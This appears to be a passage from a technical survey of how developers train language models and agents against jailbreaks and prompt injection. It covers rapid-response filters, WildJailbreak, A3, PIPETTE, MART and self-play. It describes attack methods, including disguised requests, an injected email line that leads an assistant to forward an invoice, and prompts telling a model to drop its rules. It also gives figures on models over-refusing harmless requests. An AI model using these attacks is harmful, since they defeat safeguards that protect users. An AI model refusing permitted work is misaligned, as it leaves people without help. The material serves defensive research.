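Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested one of these operations in a setting where a developer notices a new jailbreak in use and wants to block it quickly. A language model reads the observed jailbreak, summarises how it works and writes a new one that uses the same technique for a different harmful request. The team generated 1,000 such attempts for each of six jailbreak techniques and used them to adapt five kinds of defence.

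The best of the five retrained a separate model, Llama Guard 2, instead of the target model. Llama Guard 2 checks each prompt and blocks those it classes as harmful. Its new training data combined the variants with ordinary user queries. The team tested the retrained model on new harmful requests, using both the observed form of each technique and an unfamiliar variant, such as one with a different encoding or a longer prompt.

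After retraining on one observed example of each technique, the filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the familiar forms and by 93.6% on the unfamiliar variants, averaged over three target models. These reductions are relative, so about 0.4% of the original success rate remained for the familiar forms and 6.4% for the unfamiliar variants.

The generated variants accounted for most of this protection. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the team trained the filter on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained the filter on variants from 1,000 generation attempts per technique. The two training sets were equally large, so size can't explain the difference. Stronger language models also tended to write more useful variants, though the improvement was not steady.

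Another defence used a language model to write text-matching rules. Given one example of each attack technique, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the unfamiliar variants than the retrained filter's did.

Even the unfamiliar tests used modified versions of techniques that the filter had seen, so they don't show how it would handle a new technique. The test of over-refusal was also mild, because it used WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot queries, few of which look like jailbreaks. WildChat also supplied the harmless training examples, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the low refusal rate partly reflects this overlap. The results may not carry over to retraining a target model, which has to write the correct response rather than just sort prompts as a filter does.

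### Benign counterparts

WildJailbreak has four groups of examples, which cover harmful and harmless requests in both plain and disguised form.

| Group | Examples | Request | Paired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | A direct request in one of 13 categories of risk | A refusal |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | A harmless question with alarming words or a sensitive topic | An answer |
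| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | A plain harmful request disguised with jailbreak techniques | The refusal written for the plain version |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | A plain benign request disguised in the same way | An answer |

One plain benign example asks how to eliminate the risk of bacteria when preparing raw sushi. An adversarial benign example asks why left-handed people might face bias in certain fields. The question is harmless, but the prompt puts it in code words and tells the model that it need not follow its earlier rules, as a real jailbreak might.

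Without the adversarial benign group, refusal would have been the correct response to every disguised request in the training data. In its main experiment, the team trained on 50,000 examples from each group, so a model that refused every disguised request would have been wrong half the time.

To see what each group contributed, the team then fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and different parts of WildJailbreak, leaving out some of the groups. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates. HarmBench here contains plain harmful requests, WildJailbreak's own test contains disguised ones, and DAN is a collection of jailbreaks from other researchers. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but disguised requests that the model refused.

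| Safety data added | HarmBench | WildJailbreak test | DAN | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain groups only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial groups only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful groups only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Without benign examples, the model refused 136 of the 250 harmless requests, compared with four when it trained on all four groups. XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, would have missed this almost entirely, because the model had learnt to refuse disguised requests and XSTest uses plain harmless questions that sound dangerous. The model's refusal rate on that test rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%.

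More surprisingly, the model trained only on harmful examples did best on WildJailbreak's own attacks but failed on 36.7% of the DAN jailbreaks, compared with 14.0% for the model trained on all four groups. The benign examples may have made the model rely less on the form of WildJailbreak's attacks and more on the request inside them, which would help it with attacks of another form. But leaving groups out may also have shrunk the training set, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

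The row for plain groups is a control for the attack data. Training on plain requests gave excellent results on HarmBench but left the model open to most disguised requests. Adding the adversarial groups cut the ASR on DAN from 43.7% to 14.0%, so here, unlike in the *AttentionSwitch* experiment, the attacks contributed something that ordinary safety data could not. The evidence for resistance to new techniques is weaker, because WildJailbreak's test attacks use the same clusters of techniques as its training data, and jailbreaks shared online probably use many of the techniques found in chat logs.

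Benign examples can have wrong labels too. The answers in the adversarial benign group are GPT-3.5's responses to the disguised requests. If GPT-3.5 refused a harmless request and nobody removed that refusal, the example would teach the model being trained to refuse harmless requests, which the group is meant to prevent.

### Pairs built around one failure

WildJailbreak is a general collection of safety data, whereas *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that builds matched pairs of harmful and benign requests for one particular fault. The system starts with a single example of the target model behaving badly. An AI agent proposes a *hypothesis*, meaning a category of requests likely to cause the same behaviour. Another program writes harmful requests that fit the hypothesis, and the system replaces the harmful element in each to produce a benign counterpart. Before proposing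 the next hypothesis, the agent sees how often the model misbehaved on the harmful requests and how often it was too defensive on the benign ones. Each new hypothesis differs from an earlier one in at most two ways.

In the experiments, the agent ran ten iterations with five or six hypotheses each, and 20 harmful and 20 benign requests per hypothesis. The total was roughly 1,000 to 1,200 requests of each kind, a small fraction of the number in WildJailbreak. The system then fine-tunes the target on these requests and ordinary training data, adjusting the mixture after each attempt.

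The team applied A3 to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the harmful conversations, the user rejects a correct answer, and the model should stand by it. In the benign ones, the model's first answer was wrong, and it should accept the correction. The user's objection can be worded identically in both, so the model has to work out which answer is true. A model trained only on the harmful conversations would never admit a mistake.

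Training on these pairs reduced the sycophancy of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, from 68.0% to 42.0% on a benchmark from other researchers. On hypotheses kept out of training, the trained model gave in to incorrect users 5.3% of the time and wrongly resisted correct ones 1.1% of the time. A system's own held-out test can be much easier than an outside benchmark, as the gap between 5.3% and 42.0% shows. A3 reserves its most unusual hypotheses for that test, but the agent derives all of them from the same starting example in small steps.

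Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with several alternatives. Giving the model 20 of the examples in its prompt, instead of fine-tuning it, left the failure rate on held-out sycophancy hypotheses at 35%. Fine-tuning on an older sycophancy dataset made the model worse than before. A3 lowered the failure rate of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, by only a little over two percentage points, because 85% of the training mix had to be ordinary data to preserve the model's general abilities.

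In another comparison, the team generated jailbreak prompts that each nested several simple techniques. It did not use earlier results to guide the search, and it kept only the 10% of prompts that drew the worst replies. After fine-tuning on corrected replies to these prompts, the model still failed on 19% of harmful requests in the validation set and was too defensive on 8.3% of benign ones. On the held-out hypotheses, the figures were 12.7% and 0.9%. The team had aimed for a failure rate below 5%.

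Zhang and colleagues credit A3's advantage over this alternative to both its adaptive search and its continual adjustment of the training mix, but they did not test the two separately. They also didn't run A3 without the benign counterparts. The nearest comparison is a set of random mixtures in which harmful requests made up 10% to 90% of the generated data, so all of them kept some benign requests. The WildJailbreak experiment is therefore more direct evidence that the counterparts matter.

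Later tests suggest that pairing reduces over-refusal without eliminating it. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) trained four larger models with A3 as a baseline for its own method, which did better on nearly every safety test. After A3 training, the share of harmless XSTest questions that each model fully answered fell by 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points. When a model becomes too cautious, *ReSI*'s method generates and checks one benign counterpart for each harmful prompt, and it can then sample the benign requests two or three times as often.

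### Attacks mixed with general instructions

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary instructions in place of benign counterparts. It starts from a short description of a person, such as an engineer or a dog owner, rather than a list of harmful requests. It gives the description to a language model and asks it to write a question from that person that might draw a harmful reply. The finished prompt opens with the description. Another language model, the verifier, then predicts how many of six small target models would give an unsafe answer.

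The team took 2,000 prompts that the verifier predicted would work on five of the six models and had GPT-4o write a refusal for each. They added 7,000 general instructions to keep the model from becoming too cautious, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mixture. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Test set | How it relates to the training attacks | Before | After |
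|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed Hard | Same generator, with higher predicted success | 70.37% | 0.37% |
| ReNeLLM | Harmful requests rewritten and nested inside another task | 44.55% | 19.35% |
| BeaverTails | Mostly direct harmful questions | 1.57% | 0.14% |
| CodeChameleon | Harmful requests hidden by a form of encryption | 2.56% | 3.66% |

The model resisted almost every new attack from the generator that had supplied its training data. This protection carried over much less to other attacks. Nearly one in five ReNeLLM attacks still worked, and CodeChameleon attacks succeeded slightly more often than before. The CodeChameleon increase was nine successes among 820 prompts, which could easily be chance, but the results show no sign of protection. Results on BeaverTails had little room to improve, since only about 11 of its 700 prompts had worked on the original model. The experiment also did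 not include a copy of the model trained on plain harmful requests, so the drop on ReNeLLM may have nothing to do with the attacks in the training data.

Some of the training labels are also doubtful. In one prompt from the collection that supplied the training examples, a dog owner who wants to avoid unnecessary antibiotics asks which home remedies could treat an infection. A sensible answer would recommend seeing a vet, not refuse. When asked to judge whether prompts from this collection were risky, GPT-4o flagged 90% and DeepSeek's chat model only 10%. Diao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the prompts' subtlety, but many of the prompts may instead be harmless. The automatic judge used to build the data agreed fairly well with three human experts on a sample of 200, with an F1 score of 83%. The verifier was less reliable. When it predicted that a prompt would break more than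 three of the six models, it was right 68% of the time.

Every attack in this training set begins with a description of a person and is paired with a refusal. General instructions rarely begin that way, so the model could have reached 0.37% by refusing questions that do. Testing it on a few hundred harmless questions with the same kind of opening would show whether it did. The four test sets would not show this, and neither would MT-Bench, the test of general ability on which the model's score fell from 7.2 to 7.0. Diao and colleagues plan to include the descriptions at random in future evaluations, so that a model trained to react to them gains less of an advantage.

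## Updating the model without making it less useful

Once the training set is ready, the developer chooses how to update the model's weights. The main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning (RL). Each uses different parts of an attack record and can make the model worse at ordinary work.

### What each method learns from one record

The invoice record contains the user's request, the mailbox with the hostile line, the assistant's failed attempt, and the correct actions saved from a run without that line. SFT leaves out the failed attempt and trains the model to take the saved actions in the attacked mailbox. To preserve the model's ordinary skills, He and colleagues also train on saved actions from tasks without attacks. But the saved actions show only a run in which everything goes right, so if the retrained model makes a different first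 move, the data doesn't show it how to continue.

Preference training uses the failed attempt too. The developer pairs a good response $y^+$, the summary alone, with a bad one $y^-$, the forwarded invoice. A common version is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which lowers

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid p)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid p)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid p)}\right]\right)$$

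Here $p$ is the attacked input, $\pi_\theta$ the model being trained, $\pi_0$ the model before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss depends only on how probable the good response is relative to the bad one, and falls as that ratio rises. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the bad response rarer without making the good one more common. The model itself can also generate both responses. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a judge compares responses by how well they comply if the original request was benign, or deflect it if it was harmful.

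In RL, the model gets feedback on its own attempts, including mistakes that no saved answer would cover. An attempt scores 1 only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. On tasks without an attack, completing the user's task is enough. But the model learns from differences in score between attempts, so if it forwards the invoice in every attempt, all of them score 0 and it learns nothing from that record.

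### The cost in ordinary tasks

He and colleagues measured this loss of usefulness on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed after training on attacks from each of the three generators.

| Target and training | Before | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | New generator's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 61.86% | 49.48% | 53.61% | 58.76% |
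| Qwen3-4B, RL | 61.86% | 54.64% | 60.82% | 59.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 40.21% | 15.46% | 16.49% | 29.90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 40.21% | 29.90% | 25.77% | 35.05% |

Models completed more tasks after RL than after SFT in all six comparisons. The difference is clearest on Llama-3.1-8B, which completed less than half as many tasks as before after SFT on either of the first two datasets. He et al. suggest that SFT may make an agent more likely to refuse or stop whenever ordinary material contains something phrased as a command.

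Usefulness depended on the training data as well as the method. In every row, models lost less usefulness when trained on the new generator's attacks, which covered more techniques, than when trained on RL-Hammer's. Some of the smaller differences mean little, since one task is worth about one percentage point. A model can also keep its usefulness because training has changed it very little. Qwen3-4B completed 59 tasks after RL on PISmith's attacks, compared with 60 before, but attackers still succeeded on 19 of the 40 hard test tasks against it, the worst result in the study.

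### One score for a whole sequence of actions

RL with a single score gives imprecise feedback. Suppose the assistant makes six attempts at the invoice task and two of them score 1. The formula for $A$ used to train attack generators gives each success a value of about 1.4 and each failure about −0.7. In one failed attempt, the assistant reads every message, writes an accurate summary and then forwards the invoice. The −0.7 applies to the whole attempt, so training makes the accurate summary less likely along with the forwarding. In another failed attempt, the assistant notices the hostile line and stops without writing anything. This attempt also gets −0.7, although it needs the opposite correction.

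With enough attempts the errors partly cancel, because accurate summaries also appear in successful attempts. This takes longer on long tasks, since each score covers more actions. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO has a similar problem with a response that completes both the user's task and the attacker's, which is neither a good example nor a wholly bad one.

Their solution is to rate each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. The model being trained responds to the attacked input. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same input without the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token $z_t$ of that response. The feedback is

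$$A_t = \log \pi_0(z_t \mid \text{clean input}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{attacked input}, z_{<t})$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the response so far. If both models give a word of the summary a probability of 40%, $A_t$ is zero. If the trained model starts the forwarding command with a probability of 50% and the frozen copy gives it 0.1%, $A_t$ is about −6.2. Training therefore discourages the command and leaves the summary alone.

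Peng and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B with different methods on the same 19,000 examples, then trained a new PISmith attacker against each copy. With ten attempts per task, the attacker succeeded on 97.9% of tasks against the original model, 94.0% after the DPO method Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% after RL with one score per response, and 9.0% after SecOPD. The RL score recorded only whether the model had followed the injection, so RL and SecOPD differed in what their feedback measured as well as in how detailed it was. In AgentDojo, a fixed attack succeeded only slightly less often against SecOPD (4.7%) than against Meta-SecAlign (5.5%).

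When the standard is a clean input, the frozen copy is not given the injected line, so it would assign a low probability to a sentence warning the user about it. A developer who wants the assistant to warn users would need another source of feedback.

### PIPETTE's method for training agents

He and colleagues leave the injection visible to the agent and add two things to ordinary RL. The first is reasoning about the user's task. Before each action, the agent checks whether the material it has just read contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect it. It then checks that every planned action serves a goal the user authorised. A message may supply information for that goal, such as an address, but can't set a new one.

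To teach this format, the developer prompts the original model to write 384 demonstrations and fine-tunes it on them, so the method doesn't require a stronger model. During the RL that follows, a judge model scores the reasoning at each step, and this score gets half the weight of the outcome score. A quarter of the tasks contain no attack.

The second addition is token-level self-distillation, in which the model provides its own feedback. The developer knows exactly which text is hostile and can say so in a hint. After the agent has acted, the method calculates how likely each token of its response would have been under two different hints. One quotes the injection and tells the agent to ignore it ($z^+$), and the other quotes it and tells the agent to obey ($z^-$). The token's score is

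$$r_{\text{tok}} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^+, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^-, y_{<j})}$$

where $y_j$ is the token and $H'$ the attacked context. A positive score means that the token fits an agent that ignores the injection better than one that obeys it. With only the first hint, training might reward changes that the hint's format causes, such as ending the reasoning early. Both hints have the same format, so most of that effect should cancel.

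The method subtracts the average token score from each token's score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the value for the whole attempt. This shifts a token's value by at most 0.2. In the invoice example, the accurate summary in the failed attempt would still get a negative value, but one closer to zero than the forwarding command's.

An ablation on Qwen3-4B measured what each part contributed, using the attack that imitates conversation formatting as the test. Every trained version used the new generator's attacks.

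| Training | ASR | User's task completed under attack | Completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| RL on the outcome only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With reasoning checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

Plain RL accounts for nearly all of the fall in attack success rate. The reasoning checks had their largest effect on usefulness under attack, where the agent completed 48 more of the 420 tasks. Adding token scores let it complete another five of those tasks and four more of the 97 tasks without an attack. The gains from token scores are small enough to be chance, so the evidence for token-level feedback in this method is weaker than the evidence for the reasoning checks.

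### Results against fixed and adaptive attacks

The full method brought the average ASR close to zero on fixed attacks that the agents had not trained on. In AgentDojo, it fell from 33.29% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.48% to 0.43% on Llama-3.1-8B. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the same two models averaged 0.70% and 0.50%. Qwen3-4B also completed 57.86% of user tasks under attack, up from 44.48%, so its lower ASR did not come from doing less. The filter program PromptGuard had an even lower ASR on the conversation-formatting attack, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of user tasks.

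Fixed attacks no longer distinguish well between trained defences. Meta-SecAlign kept the average attack success rate (ASR) below 1% on Llama-3.1-8B. The adaptive searches, which made about 250 attempts per task, showed larger differences between defences. Each pair of figures gives the ASR on the 40 hard tasks, first for the tree search and then for the evolutionary search.

| Target model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
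|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5%, 17.5% | 2.5%, 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 0%, 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40%, 70% | 15%, 30% (SecOPD) | 2.5%, 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50%, 92.5% | none tested | 5%, 10% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was already trained to put its user's instructions above those in outside text, so its baseline in the first column already includes some defense. The evolutionary search still succeeded on 37 of the 40 tasks.

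These are strong results for the number of attempts, but the attacker was a small four-billion-parameter model. It learned about each agent only by watching the agent's behaviour, and its prompts contained nothing written for PIPETTE. A real attacker who knew about the two reasoning checks could design injections to get past them. The earlier defences are models that other teams trained on different data, so the table compares complete systems and can't show which training objective is better.

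On tasks without attacks, all four models stayed within about three points of their original scores. Qwen3-4B rose from 61.86% to 64.95% and Llama-3.1-8B from 40.21% to 41.24%, while Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each lost about one point. SecOPD's version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 84.54% of the tasks, compared with 93.81% for the original. The training and test benchmarks share no tasks, but both include tools for email, calendars, banking and files. Practice with those tools may have offset some of the loss in usefulness, and the loss might be larger in products with unfamiliar tools.

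### Rewarding answers as well as refusals

For jailbreaks, the reward has to cover harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, use a reward that needs only a label saying which kind each request is. The model first reasons about whether the request is safe, then answers or refuses. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r_f F + r_a D & \text{if the request is harmful} \\ r_f F - r_a D + (1-D)\max(\tilde h, 0) & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases}$$

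$F$ is 1 if the reply has the required format, and $D$ is 1 if it matches a list of refusal phrases. The constants $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the size of each part. A separate model scores how helpful each reply is, and $\tilde h$ is that score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives four replies to the question about which household cleaners not to mix. One is a refusal with a helpfulness score of 1, and the others are answers that score 3, 5 and 7. Without the format reward, the refusal gets a reward of $-r_a$ and the answers get 0, 0.45 and 1.34. An answer gets a positive reward only if it is more helpful than average, but even a poor answer gets a higher reward than a refusal.

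The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer to a request labelled harmless is safe, so if someone mislabels a harmful request as harmless, training encourages a detailed harmful answer. For a request labelled harmful, only a refusal earns credit beyond the format reward. A safe partial answer, such as the heist scene without the working method, earns no more than the format reward.

In the original tests, AlphaAlign cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak search, against Qwen2.5-7B from 44.42% to 0.19%. Ordinary training on refusals did just as well against PAIR, but it lowered the model's accuracy on harmless questions from 96.31% to 87.33%, compared with 93.14% for AlphaAlign. Llama-3.2-3B lost 8.3 points on school mathematics problems after AlphaAlign training, although Zhang and colleagues say that the method maintains or improves general ability.

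*PolicyAlign* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also found a drawback when it tested AlphaAlign on Llama-3.2-3B. The average ASR fell from 19.32% to 6.05%, but the score for answering harmless XSTest questions fell from 92.0% to 82.4%. SFT resisted attacks about equally well but scored only 73.2% on the harmless questions. The reward seems to reduce over-refusal compared with simpler training, but not eliminate it.

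### Forgetting earlier defences

A model can lose a defence when the developer trains it on something else, because the new loss doesn't measure how the model responds to the old attacks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured this by training two open models on three harmless tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples each of writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B. The order made a large difference. On Llama-3-8B, the rate was 10.4% straight after training on science questions when they came first, but averaged 47.7% at the end of training when science questions came last.

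The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes some of the old data into the new training set. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples from WildJailbreak to each task's 5,000 and used them in two ways. Supervised replay trains the model to reproduce the stored refusals and answers. *Logit distillation* instead trains it to keep the scores that the original model gave to every possible next token. The full loss is

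$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{replay}} + \alpha L_{\text{distil}}$$

and setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to 0 turns off one of the two. The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests are ones that resemble harmful requests, from a difficult test called OR-Bench-Hard.

| Training | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: harmless refused | Llama-3-8B: ASR | Llama-3-8B: harmless refused |
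|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Logit distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Distillation mostly preserves the original model's behaviour, including its faults. It left Mistral-7B complying with almost half of the harmful requests and Llama-3-8B refusing most of the difficult harmless ones. It therefore suits a developer who is satisfied with the latest hardened model and wants to preserve its behaviour during later training. Supervised replay can make a weak model safer, but here it made Mistral-7B refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the refusals.

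The contents of the stored set may explain much of the over-refusal. Its 350 harmful requests were plain and its 150 harmless ones were disguised, so a model could fit all 500 by refusing any plain request that sounds alarming, like those in OR-Bench-Hard. On Mistral-7B, the team also tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, using both kinds of replay. In the two task orders tested, refusals of harmless requests fell by 11 and 15 points, while the ASR rose by 6 and 1. The team did not try plain harmless counterparts to the harmful requests, which might have helped more.

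These tests mostly used plain harmful requests, so they don't show how quickly a model loses its resistance to a particular jailbreak or injection technique. Changing the original safety training is another way to limit forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a form of RL that better preserved a model's safety score during later fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

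### Choosing the proportions

Published mixtures vary widely. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a form of safety replay that adds one safe example for each new one. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) mixed 100 harmful instructions with 1,000 general conversations. A small share of replayed data can be enough for some skills. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained on repeated solutions lost 13.1 points more of a reasoning skill than a comparison model did when later training included no replay. The gap was only 1.1 points when 6.25% of each batch came from the model's own training texts. Resistance to attacks may need a different share.

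For the email assistant's second round, a developer might start with 10,000 examples:

| Part of the mixture | Examples | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks with correct actions | 2,000 | Resistance to this round's attacks |
| Attacks from the first round | 1,000 | Resistance gained earlier |
| Legitimate requests that resemble attacks | 2,000 | Willingness to forward invoices when asked |
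| Ordinary email and general tasks | 5,000 | General usefulness |

The developer of an open model may not have the original training data for the last part. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of the base model's published training data and text generated by the unmodified model. Developers can generate text that targets the skills they most want to keep, but it may also preserve the old model's mistakes.

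The number of examples can be a poor guide to their influence. Suppose answers to ordinary tasks are 400 tokens long and all other answers are 100. If SFT weights every token equally, the ordinary tasks supply 80% of the training signal despite being half of the examples, and the first-round attacks supply only 4%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the task loss and the replay loss separately. In their supervised replay, stored examples made up only 9% of the data but had as much weight as the task examples in any batch that contained both. This may be another reason the replay had a strong effect.

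After a trial run, the developer tests the model separately on each part of the training mixture. If the ASR on first-round attacks has risen from 2% to 9%, the next run needs more of those attacks or a higher weight on them. If the assistant has started refusing to send invoices to the user's accountant, the next run needs more legitimate requests. Systems such as A3 automate the search for a better mixture, but the developer still has to decide how much usefulness to give up for a lower ASR.

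## Repeating the cycle against the updated model

After a developer retrains a model on 1,000 successful attacks, most of those attacks will fail, so replaying them reveals few of the weaknesses that remain. Old attacks also become poor training material. In RL, a model that scores 1 every time it faces an attack learns as little from it as a model that always scores 0. Old attacks are still useful for detecting forgetting and as replay data, but the developer has to attack the updated model to find its current weaknesses.

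A new round of attacks also produces a different mix of failures. In the earlier example, techniques A and B each succeeded on 60% of tasks before retraining. Afterwards, A succeeded on 5% and B on 58%. If the developer now makes 100 attempts with each technique, B will account for 58 of the 63 failures, or 92%, up from half. As long as the attacker still tries B, the next training set will therefore concentrate on it, even if nobody noticed that the last one covered it poorly.

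Developers can repeat the cycle in separate rounds or continuously. In separate rounds, they freeze the model while they collect and check attacks, then train it and attack the new version. In continuous *self-play*, an attacker and a target train together, and both update after each small batch of attacks, often hundreds of times in a run. Self-play keeps the attacks matched to the current target, but separate rounds give people time to review the failures and reject a bad update.

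### MART's four rounds

*MART*, short for multi-round automatic red-teaming (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), was an early automated version of the cycle with separate rounds. The attacker and the target both started as copies of Meta's LLaMA-65B, fine-tuned on about 3,900 ordinary instructions and with little safety training. The team wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts by hand, covering different categories of harm and styles of attack, and used about 1,700 of them for training.

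The team first trains the attacker to respond to a harmful prompt by writing another in the same category and style. In each round, the attacker receives the prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes new ones like them. The target answers these, and a *reward model*, a program trained to predict human ratings, scores each answer for safety from 0 to 1. When a new prompt succeeds, the team trains the attacker to write it in response to the old prompt it was based on.

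The target is trained on its own best answers, which must score well for both safety and helpfulness. Thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best. One prompt was about what people who wanted to avoid paying tax might ask an accountant. The target's answer included a warning that this is illegal and a list of questions about legal savings. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it qualified. A curt refusal of a different prompt also scored 0.91 for safety but was excluded because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness.

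Under this selection rule, when the team sampled one answer per prompt, a prompt that defeated the target trained only the attacker, because there was no good answer to pair it with. The target instead learned from similar prompts that it already handled well. The team partly corrected this by generating extra answers with a safety reminder before the prompt in the first round, and by sampling several answers per prompt near the end. A prompt that had drawn an unsafe answer could then yield a safe one too.

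The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the reward model.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from MART's attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative fall of up to 84.7%, comes from SafeEval, a set of 752 handwritten prompts that the team kept out of training. These prompts come from the same collection as those used to train MART's attacker, and have the same categories and styles. On Anthropic Harmless, a more independent set of 2,312 prompts from another company's red teaming, the rate fell by 74%.

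On both handwritten tests, about 60% of the total improvement came in the first round. In the second round, violations on both tests fell by about a third, but the success rate of the attacker's own prompts rose slightly. That rate isn't an independent test, but it shows whether the attacker kept up with the updated model. By the fourth round only about 10% of its prompts worked, which was too few for another round, so Ge and colleagues stopped. They suggest that further progress would need attacks from people or programs outside the loop.

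The same reward model chose the training answers and scored the tests. In human ratings, the violation rate fell by just over half on SafeEval, from 17.2% to 8.0%, and from 12.1% to 4.9% on Anthropic Harmless. Training on answers that the reward model scored highly may explain some of the difference between human and automatic scores, but probably not all of it, because the reward model also flagged only about half as many violations as people did in SafeEval answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which MART had not trained.

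A comparison of attackers supports updating them. A language model that was only prompted to write attacks, and not trained on the results, produced few that worked, and the target improved little. GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, caused the most violations in the first round but became less effective after the target's first safety update. Training the target on GCG attacks also did little to improve its safety on the handwritten prompts in SafeEval, which contain no such strings.

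Between the first and fourth rounds, helpfulness on ordinary questions fell by 3% to 4%. The team did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so over-refusal could have risen undetected.

### Self-play in a single model

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removes the gap between rounds by having one model play both attacker and target. As the attacker, the model takes a plain harmful or benign request from the WildJailbreak dataset and rewrites it in disguised form. As the target, it answers the rewritten request. In each role it reasons before writing, without access to the other role's reasoning. The WildGuard classifier then judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

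The reward has two main parts, one for the harmfulness of the reply and one for whether the target refused when it should have. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

| Rewritten request | Reply | Target's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that isn't a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
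| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |

The attacker receives a higher reward when the target refuses a harmless request than when it answers, so training encourages the attacker to write convincing benign counterparts to harmful requests. This makes blanket refusal a poor strategy for the target. The target receives a lower reward for a safe partial answer to a harmful request than for a refusal, a weakness this scheme shares with AlphaAlign. The attacker also receives a reward if its rewrite stays harmful or benign like the original, and both roles receive one for using the required format.

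Opposite rewards cause a problem when the attacker and target share one set of weights. If the target wins most exchanges, nearly all of its rewards are positive and the attacker's are negative, so training would make the attacker's prompts less likely however good they were. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward for each role and divide by that role's standard deviation, a step they found critical. An attack that does better than the attacker's average then gets a positive value even if it loses.

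They also give a theoretical argument for training both sides. The game is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right]$$

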